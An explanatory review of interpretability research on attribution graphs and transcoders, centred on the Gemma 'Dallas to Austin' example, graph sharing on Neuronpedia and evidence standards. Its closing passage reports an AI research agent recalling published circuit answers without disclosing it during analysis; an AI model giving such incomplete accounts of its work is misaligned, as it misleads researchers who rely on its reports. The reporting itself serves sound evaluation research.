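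Longer paths could explain most of the gap in replacement scores, since each extra step adds some error. Raising completeness to the power of the path length gives a rough estimate of the replacement score. With the path lengths from the analogy, the estimates are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer graph, close to the reported scores. The estimates are also imprecise because they combine numbers from two prompts, but they suggest that the per-layer graph scores lower mainly because it has more steps, not because its features explain each step much worse. The cross-layer graph's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it is closer to the model.

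Shorter paths are easier to trace, because if a per-layer transcoder misses one feature in a long chain, the reader can't follow the chain any further back. But the extra steps in longer paths may be real, including the steps where the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, which the cross-layer graph left out.

Cross-layer training may encourage such omissions. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each active feature by an amount that depends on

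tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and W_dec is all the feature's output vectors joined into one. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with a strength of 1 in each. The joined vector has a length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. One early feature that writes to many layers can therefore be cheaper than a series of features, even if the model really computes an intermediate result and uses it later.

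*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, then combines the two results in its second layer. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly but computed the final answer directly from the inputs. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps.

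The researchers saw a similar difference in Gemma 2 2B, the model in the Dallas graph, when it completed part of the MIT License (a standard software license) with "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combined grammar with memory. In the cross-layer graph, "sell" traced back almost directly to features for individual words, as if the model had only memorized the text. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new texts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling". The verb features therefore seem to contribute to the output in a way that the cross-layer graph leaves out, though nobody knows the model's full mechanism for this prompt.

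Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. Anthropic constructed an example in which a model computes absolute values with two neurons, but the transcoder learns a different mechanism.

To find out which Copenhagen graph matches the model more closely, a researcher could weaken the Denmark features in one layer of the original model and measure the Copenhagen features over the next few layers. If the strengthening is real, the Copenhagen features should become less active, by roughly the amount the per-layer graph predicts. The patch must end before those layers so that the Copenhagen features can respond.

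*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a test for a whole set of transcoders. The tester replaces one MLP layer at a time with its transcoder, then replaces all the layers together twice, once giving each transcoder the original model's activations and once letting errors pass from layer to layer. If the transcoders exactly copied each layer's computation, the three results would be similar, so large differences count against them.

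If cross-layer transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps, the sender can cite a Texas step that still appears in a cross-layer graph as good evidence for the Dallas claim. Anthropic's original Haiku graph used cross-layer features and had a Texas step. If the step disappeared from Gemma's cross-layer graph, the result would be ambiguous, because the transcoder might have skipped it.

### The August 2025 report

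*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* describes how researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind repeated and extended Anthropic's work. By then there were three new implementations: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's library Attribute, and Goodfire's internal code. They were not fully independent of Anthropic, whose staff had mentored circuit-tracer's developers and helped write that report. But having several implementations makes it less likely that the main results came from a programming error.

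Lindsey and colleagues say the new versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. The behaviors were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were smaller. This is good evidence that the method works beyond Anthropic's models, but it doesn't confirm each claim about Haiku.

The researchers also compared several types of transcoder on GPT-2, using the replacement score and the number of active features:

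| Type | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-layer | Generally best, even with the same number of parameters |
| Per-layer | Worse, but not dramatically |
| Per-layer with skip connections | Lower reconstruction error, but no significant gain in replacement score |
| Incremental cross-layer, which shares weights to save memory | Similar to per-layer with the same number of parameters |
| Incremental with skip connections | Similar to cross-layer with the same number of parameters |

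The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU did slightly better than the alternatives but needed more careful tuning.

Skip connections were the main disappointment. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) had presented them as a way to make transcoders more accurate without making their features harder to interpret. EleutherAI's Gonçalo Paulo worked on both that paper and the report. The report suggests that skip connections also carry forward errors from earlier layers. The reconstruction measure includes everything the connection carries, but the replacement score includes only what comes from features, so a transcoder can imitate its layer more accurately without making the graph more complete. Skip connections seemed to help somewhat more on a small Llama model, but still less than cross-layer transcoders.

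According to Neuronpedia's announcement, the report was released with cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so outsiders could repeat analyses without training their own. Draye and colleagues later used their own software to train new cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. However, they computed the graphs with circuit-tracer, so their work is an independent check on training the features but not on calculating the edges.

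### Replications on GPT-2 Small

Goodfire compared attribution graphs with a circuit that researchers had already partly worked out by other means. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely. Much of this computation happens in MLP layers, so the task should suit transcoders well.

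In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, then tried about 100 starting years and plotted how much each feature directly promoted every possible end year. If a feature compares the two years, the end years it promotes should change with the starting year.

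The results only partly matched the known circuit. The most influential features were active before large numbers in ordinary text and promoted later years on the original prompt. But some promoted similar years regardless of the starting year, so one of them would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11. The feature ranked 14th of 137 promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

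Another, unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active on words such as "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general.

Part of the mismatch may come from choosing features on a single prompt, which favors features specific to 1711, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. The plots also measure only each feature's individual direct effect, while the comparison of years might depend on several features together. The transcoder study therefore shows that transcoders can find relevant parts of a known circuit, but not that they recover its general rule.

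A project posted on LessWrong had a more negative result on the same model, but it used ordinary SAEs and estimated their features' effects on one another from gradients, following a 2024 method by Marks and colleagues. For each of five prompts, the researchers looked at the most influential feature just before the output. Only two of these features seemed to promote the model's prediction. For example, GPT-2 gave "Again" a 95% probability after "Make America Great", but the top feature promoted capitalized transition words in general. Even in the two successful cases, the features further back didn't explain the prediction.

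The researchers concluded that working circuits probably need cross-layer features. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't try per-layer transcoders, which have produced sensible graphs in other studies. The problem could lie in the SAEs, the gradient estimates or the decision to judge each graph mainly by its top feature.

### Circuits made of neurons

If a circuit is really part of the model, researchers should be able to find it without training an auxiliary network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

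They first tested subject-verb agreement with four kinds of sentence, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. They kept the chosen neurons and set all the others to their average values. If m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_average) / (m_model − m_average)

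where m_average is the preference with every neuron at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4.0 logits, the circuit by 3.65 and the averaged model by 0.5, faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, making the circuits about as sparse as those made from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used each MLP layer's output, which mixes the layer's neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

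A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues selected connections instead of neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model and found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, similar to those in Anthropic's Haiku study. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 questions about capitals, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

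This makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artifact of transcoders. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose the neurons by hand. One of the two neurons in their "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer. The tracing method also freezes attention, as attribution graphs do, though the researchers tested the groups in the original model.

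Ameisen and colleagues had found that both types of transcoder did much better than neurons. But they chose the most active neurons, while Arora and colleagues chose those with the most influence on the output, and a weakly active neuron can be influential. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs rather than transcoders, so transcoder circuits might still be sparser than neuron circuits.

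The two approaches may also overlap more than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features correspond to neurons. The researchers examined six sets of transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and measured how closely each transcoder matched its MLP layer's response to small changes in the input. In late layers, the features that correspond to neurons accounted for almost all of the match. The other features by themselves scored only about 0.1 in most layers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

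Anyone making a claim about a transcoder feature can check whether a single neuron does the same thing. If one does, others can test the claim without the transcoder. Otherwise, the feature may still be real, because a model can spread a concept over many neurons, but the claim depends more on interventions.

### Training the same features twice

Even two auxiliary networks of the same type can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Just 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

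The missing features may be less important than this suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features reappearing across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features from different SAEs can still cover the same part of the activation space, even though each SAE divides it differently.

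The most direct evidence on circuits comes from Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li trained pairs of SAEs on two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with six different seeds. Li then tried to reconstruct the edges between one seed's features from another seed's graph. The score is

s = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared edges)

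so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than predicting no edges.

| How Li reconstructed the graph | Score |
|---|---|
| All edges, matching each feature to at most one other | 0.22 |
| All edges, using combinations of features | 0.57 |
| Edges between active features, using all of the other seed's features | 0.85 |
| Edges between active features, using only the other seed's active features | 0.47 |

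The two graphs therefore contain much of the same information, but their features don't match. The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 matters most for attribution graphs, because they normally show only active features. Li's SAEs keep the 32 strongest features at each token, so a feature that just makes the cutoff with one seed may just miss it with another. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of the drop, while adding back a random 10% reversed 11%.

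Someone comparing two Dallas graphs should therefore ask whether both have features for Texas, whether these have a similar combined influence on "Austin", and whether suppressing them has the same effect, rather than expect the nodes to match one for one. Neuronpedia lists a community tool for comparing features side by side, which could help with the first question.

Li's experiment covers one step between two layers and uses SAEs, so complete transcoder graphs could be more or less stable. A direct test would be to train two sets of transcoders for Gemma with different seeds and compare their graphs on many prompts. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

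### When different circuits can both be right

Two different circuits can both be correct. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever the contributions to it add up to at least 1.0. One circuit could reach that total with 0.6 and 0.4, and another with 0.7 and 0.3. A large model has so many possible combinations of contributions that some will almost inevitably give nearly the same total. Showing that a small circuit is enough to produce "Austin" therefore doesn't show that it is the only one the model uses.

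Different models can also solve the same task differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with around a billion parameters from several families and found no single circuit for a given ability. So even if Llama had no Texas step, Gemma could still have one.

Researchers therefore need a way to compare circuits that don't share any components. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests starting with function and treating two circuits as doing the same thing if disabling them changes behavior in similar ways. The Dallas circuits in Gemma and Llama have no components in common, but they meet this criterion fairly well. Suppressing Texas features in Gemma and Texas neurons in Llama led both models to name other states' capitals.

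Comparisons between models can also be misleading if the transcoders differ. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared Qwen 3 models of four sizes, but the transcoders for the smallest and largest had fewer active features than those for the middle two, which could have caused differences between the circuits. To check, the researchers measured how often each replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token. The smallest model had no circuit for extracting information, but its replacement model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time. Poor transcoders are therefore an unlikely explanation for the missing circuit, though matching outputs don't rule them out.

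## Sharing a graph so that others can check it

In the circuit-tracer paper, Hanna and colleagues link to their annotated graph for the Dallas analysis and write that a circuit's web address contains all the information about it. The address records which nodes they picked and how they grouped them, but a reader needs much more to check the analysis.

### What the link contains

The address starts with the model and the graph's name, "gemma-fact-dallas-austin". It then sets a pruning threshold of 0.6, stricter than the default of 0.8, and a density threshold of 1, which presumably means the viewer hides no features for being active too often. The rest lists 26 pinned nodes and five named groups.

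Feature nodes have identifiers such as 21_5943_10, for layer, feature number and position. Positions count from 0, the hidden start marker, so position 10 is "is". Three of the pinned nodes are words of the prompt and have an E in place of the layer, such as E_26865_9 for "Dallas". Another, 27_22605_10, is the output, presumably "Austin". Gemma 2 2B's layers run from 0 to 25, so 27 isn't a real layer here, and 22605 is probably the word's number in the vocabulary. The other 22 nodes are features:

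| Group | Token | Nodes | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | capital | 5 | 1–15 |
| state | state | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Texas | Dallas | 6 | 4–20 |
| preposition followed by place name | is | 2 | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | is | 4 | 7–21 |
| No group | is | 3 | 18, 20, 23 |

This is already enough to question one of the grouping decisions. Feature 15,589 in layer 20 is in the "Texas" group at "Dallas" but has no group at "is", where the model produces its answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group would therefore not directly change this feature at "is", where it might still carry information about Texas.

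According to the documentation for Neuronpedia's *graph server*, the site stores each graph's edges and activations in a separate file, sometimes over 100 megabytes, rather than in the link, and downloads the file when someone opens the link.

The link also doesn't record why the authors chose the prompt, how many graphs they discarded, which other groupings they tried or whether any interventions failed. So readers can't tell from the link whether the graph is the only one they made or the only clear one out of twenty.

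Intervention settings are missing too, and they are easy to get wrong. In circuit-tracer, an intervention lists the layer, position, feature and new value, in that order, whereas a node identifier puts the feature before the position. The node 20_15589_9 therefore becomes (20, 9, 15589, value). The value is the new activation rather than a multiplier, so multiplying an activation of 5 by −4 means entering −20. Neuronpedia's server instead accepts an amount to add, so "strength 10" could mean setting the activation to 10, multiplying it by 10 or adding 10 to it. One example in the server's documentation adds 350 to a Spanish feature and switches off a French one. The text gives the French feature's position as 7, but the code below it uses position 6. Publishing the code for an intervention is therefore safer than describing it.

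### Does the linked graph match the paper?

Hanna and colleagues say they used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features for the Dallas analysis. But Neuronpedia lists the linked graph under a set of per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind, with about 16,000 features per layer.

The node identifiers are consistent with Neuronpedia's listing. Every feature number in the link is below 16,384, whereas Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists about 98,000 features per layer for the larger cross-layer set. One "Dallas" feature in that set is number 92,499. If the link's 21 distinct features came from the larger set and their numbers were spread evenly, the chance of all of them being below 16,384 would be about (1/6)²¹, less than one in a quadrillion.

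The smaller cross-layer set also has about 16,000 features per layer, so the numbers alone don't rule it out. But Lin describes feature 5,943 in layer 21 of the per-layer set as promoting the names of cities, and in the link, 21_5943_10 is in the group "capital cities / say a capital city". This match would be unlikely if the graph used another set.

The prompts don't fully match either. The text and the linked graph both use "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the title of the results chart gives "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". If the chart's title is correct and each word is one token, "Dallas" is at position 6 in that prompt and "capital" is at position 9. In that case, anyone who copied the positions from the link would change the Texas features at the wrong word.

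The intervention also does not match the linked graph well. Three of the six nodes in the linked "Texas" group are in layers 4, 7 and 14, and per-layer features write only to their own layer. A constrained patch on layers 16 to 21 would therefore leave those three with no effect, but the authors chose that range so that every changed feature would have an effect. They probably changed a different set of Texas features from the one in the linked graph.

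The link therefore leads to a different graph from the one the text describes, and the chart names a different prompt. It isn't clear how this happened. According to Decode Research, the library supported only per-layer transcoders until August 2025, so the authors may have redone the analysis later and linked to the older graph.

None of this is a reason to doubt the Texas step. Birardi and Paulo made their own graph of the Dallas question with the 2.5-million-feature set and, using their rules, also found a group of Texas features, so the step also appears with the cross-layer transcoder. The mismatch matters more to someone who reruns the intervention with the linked features. If they got a different result, they couldn't tell whether the claim was wrong or they had tested the wrong features.

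### File formats and new feature sets

The graph file is a text file in JSON format. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, it must include a name, the model, the prompt and its tokens, and lists of nodes and edges. Each node needs an identifier, a type, a layer, a position and a label, and each edge needs a source, a target and a weight.

The fields for transcoders, software version, pruning thresholds and node activations are optional, so a file can pass the validator even if readers can't tell from it which features the author used. There is also no standard field for the replacement score or for interventions, though authors can add a description and extra settings.

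A second type of file holds the top examples for one feature. It must contain the feature's number and its examples, sorted into activation ranges, with an activation for every token. Promoted and suppressed tokens are optional, and the format has no field for the dataset. Authors can put these files on their own server or use feature pages already on Neuronpedia.

For Neuronpedia's pages, the graph file has to combine the layer L and the feature's number i into a single number:

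feature = (L + i)(L + i + 1) / 2 + i

Feature 15,589 in layer 20 becomes 121,843,834. Mistakes in this encoding can be hard to notice. If an author entered feature 253 of layer 0 as 253, the formula would decode it as feature 0 of layer 22. The validator would accept the number, and the reader would see a normal page for the wrong feature.

To add a new feature set to circuit-tracer, an author uploads the transcoder weights to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The author also supplies top examples for every feature and a configuration file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes. For the per-layer Gemma set, mntss's *gemma-scope-transcoders* provides the examples as an index and 26 files, one per layer, totalling about 4 gigabytes. Without the example files, users can compute a graph but not view it. When circuit-tracer added support for the Gemma Scope 2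 transcoders in January 2026, most of them initially lacked these files.

To add a set to Neuronpedia, the author also has to generate feature pages. Neuronpedia estimates that this takes between 30 minutes and a few hours per SAE. Its example uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The author then has to ask the site's team to add the data to its public collection.

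### When the host, labels or features change

If Neuronpedia shut down or deleted the Dallas file, the node identifiers and group names would still be readable in the address, but the edges would be gone. This is a realistic risk, since Goodfire has already retired its own feature browser. Neuronpedia's code is open and its *API and Exports* page offers full data for some feature sets, so other people could run a copy of the site. But a new copy starts empty, and its import panel doesn't check whether a download is complete.

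Authors should therefore archive the graph file themselves. Ideally they would also keep the raw graph, which circuit-tracer can save before pruning, so that readers can choose their own thresholds.

A feature's label can change even while the link to the graph still works. Feature 5,943 in the Dallas diagram got the label "cities" when Lin changed the labelling method in June 2025, so people who opened the graph before and after the change could have seen different descriptions of the same node. The group names stay the same because they are part of the address. An author who relies on an automatic label should copy it into the paper, along with its date and the method that produced it.

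Changing the feature set is worse, because an identifier is meaningful only within its own set. The larger cross-layer set also has a feature 15,589 in layer 20, but there is no reason to expect it to be related to Texas.

Regenerating a graph after a software update can also produce a different result. Since version 0.2.0, for example, circuit-tracer has automatically added the start marker to prompts and ignored it when calculating attributions.

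### A record for the Dallas claim

A short table published with the link would cover most of what is missing. Here it is for the Dallas claim, using the circuit-tracer paper and its link unless another source is named:

| Item | Dallas claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | Gemma 2 2B represents Texas as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin" |
| Model | Gemma 2 2B; version of the weights not reported |
| Transcoders | Text: cross-layer, 2.5 million features. Link: per-layer, about 16,000 features per layer |
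| Software version | Not reported |
| Prompt | Text and link: "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Chart: "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" |
| Selection | Example from the Claude 3.5 Haiku study; number of prompts tried and graphs discarded not reported |
| Target token | One output pinned, presumably "Austin"; outputs used to compute the graph not reported |
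| Thresholds | 0.6 for nodes in the viewer; thresholds used to make the graph not reported |
| Scores | Not reported; Birardi and Paulo give 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement |
| Error share | Not reported |
| Grouping | By hand, with members listed in the link; rule and alternatives tried not reported |
| Intervention | Texas features × −4 at "Dallas" and California features × 10, constrained to layers 16–21; top answer became "Sacramento" |
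| California features | Identifiers and position not reported |
| Other strengths and failed attempts | Not reported |
| Controls | Not reported |
| Other prompts | Graph for Oakland contained California features; same intervention on other prompts not reported |

The paper introduces a software library and uses Dallas as a demonstration, so some of these gaps are understandable. The library comes with a notebook of annotated Gemma graphs and interventions, which is a good place to look for the missing settings.

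The error share can't be worked out from the replacement score, because unpinned features lower that score just as error nodes do. Birardi and Paulo count 21 features in the five groups, but the linked diagram has 19 feature nodes in groups and three outside them, so they may have scored a slightly different version.

The phrase "default settings" is too vague to identify a graph's thresholds. Circuit-tracer's default edge threshold is 0.98, but the example code in the paper uses 0.95 and the example for Neuronpedia's server uses 0.85. The name of a transcoder set can also be too vague. Neuronpedia's feature pages for layer 20 of the per-layer set list the exact version, which averages 11 active features per token, and an author can copy the version from there.

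Birardi and Paulo's own experiments show why the last two rows matter. When they repeated their Dallas swaps with random features from outside the named groups, with the same number in each layer, the model never answered "Austin". They also tried three other kinds of question:

| Question | Successful swaps | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% |
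| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The first row alone could mislead a reader into expecting the method to work equally well on any two-step question. Even for capitals, the method could rarely push the model toward the capitals of a few states, such as Nevada and Vermont. Birardi and Paulo suspect this is because the model gives those capitals a low probability to begin with. If an author tested the Texas step only on prompts like these, a failed swap would be weak evidence against that step.

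## How a common viewer changes what counts as evidence

Anyone with the link to the Dallas graph can discover that the graph and the paper describe different sets of features. If the graph were available only as a printed diagram, a reader who suspected this would have had to load the model and repeat the analysis to check. Researchers draw different conclusions from how easy such checks have become.

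### Three views of the shared format

On the most optimistic view, open inspection raises the standard of evidence. In their August 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues encourage readers to make their own circuits on Neuronpedia, which "does not require provisioning any infrastructure". Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by then. A reader who doubts the "Texas" group can open all six nodes in a browser and object to a particular one, and an author who expects this has a reason to group features carefully. The argument depends on readers inspecting the nodes, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

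Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about what a graph establishes. They compare this kind of work to cataloguing finch beaks, which helped inspire the theory of evolution. Graphs "offer circuit hypotheses", which researchers then test with interventions or other targeted experiments. Patel and colleagues likewise treat circuit tracing as "a tool for hypothesis generation". Their example is rhyming couplets, where graphs suggested planning and separate studies then had to work out how far this was true.

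If graphs are a source of hypotheses, they should be compared with sources that take less work. Lindsey and colleagues list several, including watching how a model behaves on well-chosen prompts and asking a language model to guess the steps. Anyone could guess Dallas → Texas → Austin from the question alone, so on this prompt the graph is mainly useful for finding which features to change in an experiment.

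A more critical view is that researchers come to favor claims the format can display. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a tendency to assume that a phenomenon is organized at "the level where the method returned promising results". In one of their examples, researchers could still decode details of a task from many prefrontal cortex neurons together after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those details. A catalogue with one page per neuron would not have shown that the remaining neurons jointly carried this information.

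Hu and colleagues are writing about interpretability methods in general. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which introduces another tool, has a similar criticism of Neuronpedia itself: the site centers on "features learned by sparse autoencoders" rather than on the model's own neurons and concepts chosen in advance. (Neuronpedia does host millions of neurons, but most of its newer tools are for features.)

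Attribution graphs also suit some claims better than others. They work well for claims about one next token, active features and MLP steps in a fairly small open model. It is much harder to draw a graph that shows why a model attended to a word, or one that traces a decision spread over a long conversation. If readers come to expect a graph, researchers have a reason to choose questions that produce a good one.

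### What seven papers report

Published work gives some idea of how reliable these views are. The table below covers seven papers from 2025 and 2026 that use circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia or the same kind of graph. Six have already come up. The seventh, *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses circuit-tracer's rankings to search for a small set of features that is enough to determine a model's next token.

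The sample combines papers picked in advance with results from preprint searches. The main search query included Gemma 2 2B, so the table can't show how common that model is. Seven papers are also too few to estimate how common any research practice is. A detail marked with a dash may still appear in the paper's appendix or code.

| Paper | Model and features | Prompts | Node threshold | Graph scores | Interventions | Controls |
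|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues (Dallas example) | Gemma 2 2B; text and link disagree on the set | Dallas and Oakland | 0.6 in the viewer | – | Texas features replaced with California's | – |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen 3, up to 14B; transcoders | "A" or "an" sentences, couplets | 0.8 | – | Features suppressed or strengthened | Random active features |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B; cross-layer, 2.5 million features | 82 questions of four kinds | – | Completeness and replacement, for Dallas | 44,596 runs | Random features; most influential features |
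| Patel and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B; per-layer | 100 on capitals, 1,000 from Wikipedia, 15 existing graphs | 0.7 or 0.4 | – | Groups switched off or doubled | Random groups, for the label tests |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B; – | 1,820 on sentiment, 2,191 factual | – | – | Features held fixed while the prompt changes | Top features from circuit-tracer |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B; own per-layer set | – | – | – | On the replacement model | – |
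| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Gemma, Qwen and Llama; 13 open sets | 30 for graph scores | Several | Replacement | – | MLP neurons |

At least six of the papers changed features and looked at the output, so researchers do seem to act on the idea that a graph needs further tests. But the tests vary a lot in strength. Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a model whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders, so their results are evidence about the replacement rather than the original. They inspected the differences qualitatively. Birardi and Paulo used two kinds of control and let attention change during the intervention, so their successes don't depend on frozen attention patterns.

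Only two of the papers appear to give replacement or completeness scores. Without these, a reader can inspect every node in a diagram and still not know how much of the influence the diagram leaves out. Public graphs partly make up for this because others can score them. For example, Birardi and Paulo scored the annotated Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues had published without scores.

Yu and colleagues show why ranking features is not the same as testing them. They fixed the values of the features with the largest contributions in a graph, then made small changes to the prompt, such as adding a neutral opening. On the sentiment task, the model's output stayed the same 46% of the time with the top three features and only 31% with the top ten. Their method reached 92% with an average of 1.5 features. The comparison favors their method, though, because it selects features by the same measure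 the researchers report. The method also holds each feature at 6.5 times its highest recorded value, so the usual doubts about very strong interventions apply.

These weaknesses predate the common viewer. In *Position*, Zezheng Lin (not Neuronpedia's founder) and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024. None had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims depended on. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without discussing those assumptions separately, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but their two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one.

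The slogan "Validation is not identification" applies to the Dallas example, where the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is a validation result. The unstated assumption is that the California features didn't produce "Sacramento" by themselves, which is why the later test that suppressed the Texas features alone was useful.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a broader checklist for interpretability results. Researchers would check whether attribution scores match causal effects, how much of the behavior the explanation covers, and whether the explanation still holds after changes such as rewording. They would also test whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior, and whether people can understand and use the explanation. A common viewer helps directly with understanding, but researchers still have to run the other tests.

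### How defaults become conventions

The Dallas prompt became a standard test for attribution graphs through reuse, without anyone choosing it as one. It came from the Haiku study, and Hanna and colleagues reused it to demonstrate their library, circuit-tracer. Birardi and Paulo then needed a human-annotated graph to compare with their automatic groups. The Dallas graph was the only one available for their questions about state capitals, so every swap in that comparison aimed to produce "Austin". Patel and colleagues also took their human baseline from circuit-tracer's annotated graphs.

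In this way, annotations that people made to demonstrate software have become reference answers. Older reference answers have turned out to be doubtful. One published circuit for the small model Pythia-160M includes an attention head described as attending to the previous token. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A method that described the head more accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the published answer.

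The choice of model has a similar history. Early users of Neuronpedia had to use Gemma 2 2B because it was the only model the site could make graphs for. Labels, annotated graphs and published results then accumulated for that model, giving later researchers a practical reason to choose it too. Software settings spread in the same way. Patel and colleagues kept all of circuit-tracer's defaults except the node threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the limit of 7,500 feature nodes, on the grounds that the remaining features are unlikely to be important and large graphs fit poorly in memory. That is sensible for short prompts, but the number of features that matter in a long prompt does not depend on memory limits.

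Researchers also tend to describe a feature from a few of its strongest examples. Patel and colleagues gave their labelling model five texts per feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for explaining features, ranks examples by their highest activation and keeps up to 12. Both choices leave out weaker activations.

*SAEVerbalizer* takes examples and existing explanations from Neuronpedia's bulk export and leaves out features without an explanation. A label generated to make a page easier to browse can thus become research data. The scores attached to labels have the same problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) argues that data used for such scores contain structural shortcuts, so a scorer may not need to read the explanation at all. The researchers retrieved stored scoring runs from Neuronpedia but couldn't tell which version of the scoring code produced them, because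 the site's 2025 software installed that code without specifying a version. Two candidate versions gave the same result on a sample of 500 features, so not knowing the version probably did no harm in this case.

### Agreement from shared inputs

Agreement between studies normally makes a conclusion more credible, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose a feature's label has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that creates a false Texas step. If five studies each used a different feature with its own independently written label, the chance that all five labels were wrong in this way would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five studies took their label from the same Neuronpedia page, the chance would be one in ten, and the last four studies would do nothing to reduce it. A Texas step made of neurons in Llama therefore supports the general claim better than another graph from the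 same Gemma transcoders.

Famous examples are also a problem because the language models that now help with the analysis may be able to recall the published answers. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of six published circuits. Its explanations often matched those of the human experts. But when asked directly, Claude could list the attention heads in one of the circuits and the role of each without running any experiments. It had not mentioned recognizing that task during the analysis, and its explanations contained mistakes, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that it could recall the answer.

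The researchers scrambled part of the agent's experimental results to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than about 70% of each result was random. The agent was therefore using the experiments to some extent, but it could have performed well at lower noise levels either by relying on memory or by detecting the pattern despite the noise.

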